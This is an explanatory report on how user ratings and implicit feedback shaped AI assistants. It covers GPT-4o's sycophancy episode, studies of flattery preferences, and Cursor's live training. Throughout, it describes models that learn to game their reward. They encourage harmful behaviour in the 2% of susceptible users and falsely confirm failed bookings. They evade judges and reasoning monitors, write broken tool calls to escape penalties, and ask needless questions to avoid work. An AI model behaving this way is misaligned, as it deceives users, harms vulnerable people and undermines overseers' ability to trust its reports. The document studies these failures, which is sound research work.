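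The new thumbs signal looks less decisive because it was added in April and can't have caused the sycophancy that came before it. The late-March version that OpenAI restored, which employees called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". In March, he and other company leaders had begun receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had.

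OpenAI's two posts also differ on when it began using thumbs ratings. The first presents them as a routine part of how the company teaches its models to follow its principles, while the second presents the signal as new in the April update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings less directly, for instance to select training examples or train a broader reward model, and then made them a separate reward signal in April. OpenAI has not clarified this.

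Other kinds of preference feedback may have pushed GPT-4o toward flattery earlier. People involved in its training said that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. If so, those choices may explain more of GPT-4o's character than the thumbs signal does, and the April update may have added to an existing bias.

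Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, later tested something similar on 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, each for a particular invented user. They compared the models' answers with and without a one-paragraph description of that user placed just before the message.

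The description increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, and only 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus. The effect shrank when the researchers put a long conversation between the description and the message. They found only a weak preference for validating answers in three public collections of human comparisons, and it was often largest where the user was right.

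These results make it plausible that memory contributed to the April incident, but they don't show how its effect compared with that of other causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used no thumbs ratings and did not train any model on the human comparisons. Their user profiles were synthetic and more explicit than the scattered facts a real assistant might remember.

The causes may also have strengthened one another. Rewards change a model most when it already gives both kinds of answer fairly often, as with the coin-flip prompt. If memory or new data made GPT-4o flatter more often during training, the thumbs signal would have had more flattery to reinforce. This would fit OpenAI's statement that the changes looked harmless individually, but nobody outside the company can check whether it happened.

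The evidence supports the claim that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the failure, and OpenAI's staff seem to have thought the contribution was large. It does not support the common claim that these ratings alone caused GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Outside observers also disagreed about OpenAI's motive. Lambert wrote that many respected people in AI thought the company had made the change intentionally and reversed it only because of the backlash. Lambert disagreed, because people who train model behaviour at the leading companies had said they weren't thinking about user retention at all. But according to later New York Times reporting, the product team was watching return visits closely, and good results on that measure counted in favour of HH, even if the trainers weren't trying to raise retention.

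### A bias that honest raters share

The episode shows that user ratings can help push a live assistant in a harmful direction without an attacker. The raters did not coordinate, and presumably most of them just clicked on answers they liked.

Defences like those tested for Chatbot Arena would not have helped, because they look for voters who behave differently from the majority, and here the problem was in the majority's own ratings. Collecting more ratings from honest users would not have diluted the bias either, because the new raters would probably have shared it.

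This doesn't mean that a few attackers could have done the same. In the invented example, users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.30 ahead of the frank one. If honest users had instead rated the two equally, attackers who always gave flattery a thumbs-up and frankness a thumbs-down would have had to cast 30% of the ratings to create the same gap. At the estimated 2.5 million ratings a day, that is 750,000 a day, far more than an attack on an obscure subject would need.

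No one chose the outcome either. An attacker usually wants a specific change, such as a false fact or a favoured brand, whereas the April update changed the model's general manner toward users. The speed of the correction also depended on how obvious the change was. HH was absurd enough to attract public ridicule within two days. GG's milder sycophancy remained in ChatGPT's default model until August because OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

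### What OpenAI changed

In its longer post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy before each launch, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It would also announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In the earlier post, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback.

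OpenAI did not commit in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said in a public Q&A that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback, which suggests it meant to use the ratings more carefully. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

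For GPT-5, its next major model, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change in live A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 | Baseline |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
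| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not reported |

In the earlier example, such a signal would subtract points from the flattering answer. At a ratings weight of 0.5, that answer leads by 0.05, so a penalty of 0.05 would keep flattery at its original 20%, and a larger penalty would reduce it. Shapira and colleagues proved that a correction of this form, applied where the user is wrong, is the smallest change to the trained model that stops training from increasing sycophancy. But it requires a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement. If the detector confuses agreement with politeness, or misses subtle agreement, training will favor answers that benefit from the mistake.

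The same caution applies to OpenAI's scores, because the company designed the measure, trained the model to do well on it, and reported the results itself. OpenAI does not specify whether it used the same grader in training and testing. If it did, some of the improvement may be specific to that grader. The live results are more convincing because they come from a random sample of answers to real users, although a person or a model still had to judge which answers were sycophantic. Researchers elsewhere agreed that GPT-5 handled people in distress better than GPT-4o had. A team at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

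In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It reported 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

OpenAI kept using preference feedback in the product. GPT-5 launched with a router that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users prefer an answer and when they switch models by hand.

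### The protests that brought GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. They protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and within days Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his reply on Reddit: "ok, we hear you all on 4o".

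Sycophancy was only part of what the #Keep4o protesters missed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Many complained about losing the right to choose. Because 59% of the posts fitted none of the study's categories, these shares are weak evidence of how common each feeling was among the protesters.

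A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Users' experiences with GPT-4o made up 15%, and opinions of OpenAI's response and trustworthiness another 15%. Organising the campaign accounted for 11%, and users' rights and AI governance for 10%.

The campaign was also a form of feedback, and like the thumbs ratings, it favoured warmth. OpenAI later wrote that this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the next two versions, which gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Commercial pressure also favoured warmth. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

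Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. By February 2026 a California judge had agreed to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which was live for only a few days, and some began earlier. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after he killed himself, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025.

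In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people might have preferred it, since only paying customers had access and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. According to people briefed on the decision, officials gave another reason in internal meetings, which was that the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

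More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead with it. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, OpenAI's interface for other software, and some users began training copies on its answers, using their own computers.

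## What Claude users reward with a thumbs-up

When OpenAI explained its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, it published none of the ratings involved. Anthropic's researchers have since analysed more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Conversations that could mislead users or take decisions out of their hands received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

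### Conversations that could mislead or take over

The researchers say that a conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, a woman might describe an argument with her boyfriend and ask whether she was wrong, and Claude might reply that he is manipulative and that she should leave him. Claude has only her account, and she might end the relationship because of a verdict she would not have reached herself. The researchers say "potential" because the advice may be right, and a chat rarely shows what the user's own values would have led them to do.

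Language models classified the conversations, which helped protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that had almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each of the three risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user telling Claude they regretted sending a message it wrote.

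On a test set, over 95% of Opus's grades were within one step of the human grade. This is a loose standard, because one step separates mild from moderate and the main results depend on that boundary.

Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

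### What the ratings showed

The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group of rated conversations with the share across all rated conversations.

| Risk to the user | Example of a severe case | Thumbs-up share where the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up share where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | Above average | Above average |
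| Moral judgments that aren't their own | The user says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions that don't fit their values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Above average | Well below average |

Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it can't be explained simply by programmers giving many thumbs-down to faulty code, which would make personal conversations look popular by comparison.

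The last column suggests that users give a thumbs-down when they notice harm. Someone who regrets sending a breakup message that Claude wrote can come back and complain. But a user who comes away from a conversation believing that their colleagues are spying on them thinks Claude has helped, and may give it a thumbs-up.

Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, which seem to be the more common harm. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Both figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never return to the conversation to say so.

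The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The researchers could not identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time, but the people who give ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain, and emotional conversations make up more of the rated conversations. The ratings a company trains on can therefore change from year to year without anyone trying to manipulate them.

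### What the ratings can't show

A Claude rating applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the risky part. Users also choose whether to rate, and those who do may differ from the much larger number who never do.

The most important limit is that users didn't see an alternative answer. A reward model helps training by ranking different answers to the same prompt. If people who ask Claude to settle their arguments give a thumbs-up to almost any answer, their high approval isn't evidence that they prefer a firm verdict to a more cautious reply. The ratings would then do little to make Claude more directive.

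The definitions may also explain some of the result. Opus graded the risks to users' judgments and actions partly by how much the user deferred to Claude. It is more likely to count a user who writes "perfect, I'll send this" as handing over a decision, and that user is also more likely to be pleased. This explanation is weaker for false beliefs, where the grade depends mainly on whether Claude confirmed something untrue.

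### Testing a trained reward model

Sharma and colleagues then examined a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Unlike the ratings, the model's scores let them compare several answers to the same prompt.

Opus wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a risky answer, for example by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably drew such answers from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each without those instructions, and Opus judged which were disempowering.

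The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. As N grew, the share of disempowering answers among those kept barely changed. It would have risen if the reward model favoured such answers and fallen if it disfavoured them.

In one of the published examples, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both answers recommend eating before going back to work. The first is phrased as orders and got a reward model score of 0.838. The second ends by asking what sounds more doable and got −0.139. If these scores work like those in the formula for side-by-side choices, they correspond to about a 73% chance that a person would prefer the first answer.

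Many people would reasonably agree with that choice, since the user had asked for a decision. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes distinguished between answers with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". The test may therefore count some ordinary helpfulness as disempowerment, so the reward model's neutrality is less worrying for minor decisions than for delusions.

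The comparison with the ratings suggests that curated training can remove much of the bias in raw approval but doesn't automatically reverse it. This evidence is indirect, because the ratings came from real conversations and the test used invented ones chosen to be difficult.

A neutral reward model also offers little protection if a company adds raw ratings as a second reward signal. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, the main signal reduced flattery by scoring the frank answer higher. If it scored the two answers equally, any weight on ratings would give the flattering answer the higher total reward. With the same training strength and a ratings weight of 0.1, flattery would rise from 20% of answers to about 31%, whereas with the original main signal it would fall to about 6%.

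### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

Several experiments in 2026 had people talk to different versions of an assistant, a comparison that wasn't possible with the Claude ratings. Most found that people prefer a version that takes their side.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial assistants do, and for the others it didn't. People who talked to the agreeable version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers higher. An earlier version of the paper (2025), which covers two of the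 experiments, found that people rated the agreeable version's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

People also choose agreement when they can try the alternatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled assistants. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their reasoning. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, against 33% expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

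A side-by-side vote in a personal conversation may record which assistant made the user feel understood, although a company could easily read it as a judgment of the advice. The same project included a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those who used the agreeable assistant kept rating its conversations as more helpful than the neutral one's. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. Thumbs ratings would capture users' satisfaction with the assistant but not its effect on the rest of their lives.

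Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people reward accuracy. They compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly sycophantic. In a benchmark where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

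Two hundred other people then discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. It also most often left people less confident in their opinions, in 14% of discussions compared with 4% for the ordinary version. A user who becomes less sure of an opinion may have learned something, but has less reason to click thumbs-up.

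Tone may explain part of this result. Naveed and Fain instructed the accurate version to stay respectful, but they did not vary warmth separately from agreement, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement.

### Extra flattery earned nothing more

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a slight preference in the opposite direction. Their 1,510 participants made decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how much tax someone owed, mostly with real money at stake. Before some of the decisions, they talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one told to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of the arguments it raised, and the other chatbot did so in 77%.

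People rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers carried out that choice for a random 1% of participants, so it could have real consequences. All these effects were tiny. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points, nearly three times as much as the extra sycophancy lowered it.

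The table gives the advantage of the more agreeable assistant in each experiment. A negative number means that people preferred the less agreeable one.

| Study | People | Comparison | Advantage of the more agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | 800 | About as agreeable as commercial assistants, against one that didn't take the user's side | +0.46 of 7 points for quality |
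| Ibrahim and colleagues | 500 | Told to agree, against neutral and challenging | Chosen by 54.6% |
| Naveed and Fain | 200 | Ordinary, against accuracy first | +0.78 of 5 points for respect, +0.64 for satisfaction, +0.52 for trust |
| Naveed and Fain | 200 | Told to be sycophantic, against ordinary | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | Told to be more sycophantic, against ordinary | −0.07 of 5 points for usefulness, −0.03 for enjoyment |

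The results are consistent with each other if approval rises as an assistant moves from challenging people to agreeing with them about as often as today's products do, and then levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers suggest that companies may already have matched their models to the amount of agreement users like.

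The kind of sycophancy also matters. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026), 877 people read chats between a chatbot and someone else, then rated the chatbot. They trusted it less when it seemed obsequious, for example by flattering excessively, and more when it seemed excited to talk. Their ratings of its uncritical agreement had no clear link to a good or bad opinion of it. Flattery may be easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else, so the users in those chats might have been less critical.

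The levelling-off in these experiments may not occur in a real product. OpenAI's test users preferred the GPT-4o version that the company later withdrew. They could talk about their own affairs for as long as they liked, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had at most four minutes on an assigned task. The experiments also asked every participant for an opinion, whereas only a few users of a real product choose to rate answers. Averages can also hide people who want far more flattery than others, which matters if a model learns to identify them.

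### Which attacks honest ratings would help

The best-supported finding is that honest raters tend to mark down an assistant that challenges them, even when it is more accurate. They are also unlikely to mark down a falsehood they have come to believe. There is only weak evidence that they want ever more flattery.

This bias would make some attacks easier than others. Someone trying to make an assistant confirm a popular misconception would need fewer dishonest votes than with unbiased raters, because many users would sincerely give those answers a thumbs-up. Someone trying to make it insult its users would have almost all honest raters voting against them. Extra honest ratings would dilute the second attack but could strengthen the first.

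## Models that learn to game the people who rate them

Preference training can teach a model to exploit raters' weaknesses even without an attacker, because an answer can earn a good rating either by solving the user's problem or by hiding a failure to solve it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises in a way its engineers did not intend.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test how far models can learn to game the people who rate them. In 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported reward hacking in a live coding assistant that it trains on its customers' behaviour.

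### A training loop with simulated users

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations for four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels tempted to drink, gamble, steal or the like | Support for giving in | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its risks |
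| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | The user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The good experience that followed if the user went ahead | To omit the downsides, so that more users went ahead |
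| Political questions | The user's question reveals their politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A second language model rated the answers. In most settings this was another copy of Llama, but in the action advice setting it was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, because Llama did not behave realistically enough there. The researchers told the rater to take the user's perspective and give each answer 1 to 10 points. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater gave each one, so an answer with a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5 scored 6.8.

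Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model talked to simulated users, by default in 160 conversations per environment.
2. The researchers ranked the conversations by score, gave the best sixteenth a thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth a thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
3. They trained the model on these labels with one pass of KTO.
4. The new model held the next round of conversations.

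They chose this indirect procedure because the rating model was bad at giving thumbs as rarely as real users do. The procedure makes the labels relative, because some conversations are always in the best sixteenth, even if the differences are tiny. If 2% of the answers are slightly more indulgent than the rest and always rank at the top, they receive 32% of the thumbs-ups. The next model gives such answers more often, and the most indulgent of those then rank at the top. Over several rounds, this can lead to answers that the original model would almost never have given.

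### What the models learned

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers because the original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations, so KTO had few harmful answers to reinforce. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wondered about selling medication from work to buy more tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever.

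Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, also became more harmful. A different training method, in which the model only imitated the best conversations, had similar effects but worked more slowly and less reliably.

Some of the behaviour also carried over between settings. A model trained only on action advice falsely confirmed bookings when the researchers tested it on booking assistance.

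The model exploits a different weakness in each setting. In booking assistance, even a careful user would give a good rating because they can't see the failure. In therapy talk, the user sees the whole answer but approves of advice that harms them. Real people in that situation vary much more, and many would prefer an honest answer.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly and had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. The others rated sound advice highly and had profiles describing them as independent. The model saw each profile as notes from earlier conversations, much like the memory feature of a commercial assistant.

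Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers also sent the model two nearly identical messages whose senders differed only in their character traits, and it answered one harmfully and the other well.

In a variant with equal numbers of both types of user, the clue to a user's type was a color preference. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to treat the two groups differently, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

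In another variant, the two types of users sent identical opening messages without profiles, so the model could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Because half of the users were susceptible, wrong guesses carried a smaller penalty than they would if only a few were.

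These behaviours resemble the backdoors that attackers plant in preference data, except that nobody chose the trigger. The model learned it during training from an ordinary correlation between who the users were and what they rated highly.

### Why averages hide the harm

Suppose a company's model encourages harmful behaviour in every conversation with the 2% of therapy users who are susceptible, and in no others. If 2% of all chats are therapy conversations, one chat in 2,500 is harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 random chats has a 96% chance of missing the problem, and one who reads 100 random therapy conversations still has a 13% chance of missing it.

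If susceptible users raise their ratings from 4 to 9 and nobody else changes theirs, the average rating rises by 0.1 points. A company that compared the two versions in an A/B test would see this small gain and might launch the harmful one.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests, one with quiz questions to which users added their own guess and one that asked for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They also measured how often the models produced toxic sentence completions. Models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference.

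The benchmarks contain no notes about a lonely or trusting user who wants to gamble, so they rarely trigger the behaviour. Testers would have to examine conversations like those in training, separately for each type of user. Outsiders usually can't do this because only the company has the data.

### Safeguards that backfired

The researchers first tried to keep the model safe by adding preference data to every round of training, drawn from two public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe answers. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training examples, it reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. In therapy conversations, it improved the model's benchmark scores without removing the harm, so a company that relied on those scores would have trusted the model more even though it was still dangerous.

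They then had GPT-4o-mini act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to spot harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale, with any conversation scoring above 2 removed. In another version, they counted the rejected conversations as thumbs-downs instead of discarding them. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best, and harm remained.

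In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect because a doubt about the weather can be good advice. The judge missed it even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions explicitly classed hiding an error from the user as deceptive. In action advice, the judge also often failed to recognise subtle nudges.

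The problem was different for therapy talk and political questions, where the judge recognised most harmful answers and the conversations left in the training data were borderline at worst. The model still learned to give extreme answers from them. Presumably the ratings favoured the more indulgent of the acceptable answers, and training extended this preference beyond the examples. In these settings, cleaning the training data was not enough, but a company could use the same judge to block harmful answers before they reach users.

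According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training models to be truthful carries a similar risk, because it can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

A monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for openly bad intentions would have missed most of the harm. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible to write down its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that a man three days off methamphetamine needed a small dose to keep his job. Training had not involved any written reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect. The researchers examined these texts only qualitatively, and their prompt pressed the model unusually hard to explain its motives.

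### How much simulated users can prove

The obvious objection is that a prompted language model, not real people, decided what users liked. The booking tool also always failed, and the profiles stated people's weaknesses outright. Williams and colleagues concede that the action advice scenario was unrealistic because harmful choices led to good experiences and better ratings. The training also relied entirely on users' approval, whereas companies such as Meta and OpenAI combine it with other reward signals.

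The researchers reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. If a model can single out 2% of users, only a few real people need to reward harmful answers for this to happen. That seems likely, because conversations that could mislead Claude users got an above-average share of thumbs-up from them. Williams and colleagues did not run the experiment with real users because it would have been costly and possibly unethical. They point to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study with real evaluators, in which preference training made a model better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

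Meta's test of training on hearts partly checks the simulation's findings on live users. Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in emotional conversations, namely role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often, because goodbyes earn hearts, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. So training on real reactions did exploit a quirk in how people rate. The simulation's most worrying result was that the model treated vulnerable users differently. Meta's study did not examine this, and no later study on live users seems to have done so.

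### Feedback that users give without rating anything

A company can also learn from what people do after an answer, such as continuing the conversation, copying a paragraph, or deleting the code the assistant wrote. Researchers call this implicit feedback. It is far more plentiful than thumbs ratings because everyone who uses the product supplies it, but it is harder to interpret. Someone may continue a conversation because the answer was interesting, or because it was wrong and they need to ask again.

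*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such behaviour to develop the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several reactions, including whether a user would write again within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. Only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up were reliable enough to help select training examples.

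Cursor relies on implicit feedback much more directly. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key or ignores. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains the feature with rewards for accepted suggestions and penalties for rejected ones. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

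$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while programmers saw fewer unwanted ones.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor records how programmers respond to Composer's work and converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Engineers then update the weights and run the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from the company's own programmers.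 If the scores haven't dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new version to customers. The cycle takes about five hours.

This speed lets Cursor train each version on reactions to that version or a very recent one. A reward describes how people reacted to a particular model's behaviour, so engineers who keep training on old reactions can push a habit past the point where users still like it.

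Besides live training, Composer learns through reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks in simulated environments that closely imitate the real editor, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Live training is meant to correct what the simulation gets wrong, especially how people react.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor A/B tested versions on customers who let the editor choose their model. Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and answers came 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble behaviour that Cursor trains on, so the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update. Still, keeping code in a project is a more demanding measure than liking an answer, because a programmer usually has to run the code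 and keep working with it.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

During live training, Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid bad scores, one of which was to write invalid tool calls. A tool call is a short instruction in a fixed format that the model writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to write them on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it escape the penalty.

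Training can produce the broken calls without any plan by the model, although Cursor describes them as deliberate. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call is discarded and contributes nothing to training. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

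Composer's other trick was to ask questions instead of editing code. Part of its reward came from its edits, so it could avoid the risk of a penalty for bad code by asking the user to clarify the task. Some questions are useful, since an ambiguous request can lead to a lot of wasted work. But the reward never made asking less attractive than a risky edit, however many questions Composer had already asked, and the share of answers containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

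A score of 0 for doing nothing works as intended in Tab because programmers can keep typing, but in Composer it let the model avoid work that people had asked it to do.

### Do real users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any flaw in how the company collects or converts feedback can become a source of reward. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get something done and react badly when they don't, which helps the company find the flaw.

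Other evidence from inside the company partly supports this. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Composer 2 research lead Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to raise its reward. Live training removes the difference between the simulated and real environments.

Users of Meta's chatbot characters exposed a problem more clearly. Nie and colleagues' reward model preferred version 12's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on real users' prompts, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a seven-day A/B test, the share of people who engaged with the characters hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. The team concluded that version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model rather than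 to please people, and now treats a reward-model preference above 65% as a warning.

Cursor's own examples fit the argument less well. Users could not expose the broken calls through the reward, because Cursor threw those examples away. Cursor found the excess of questions through monitoring rather than bad scores. Cheating can also be caught in simulated training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model learned in simulation to recover deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it again, and Cursor found this with automated monitoring tools.

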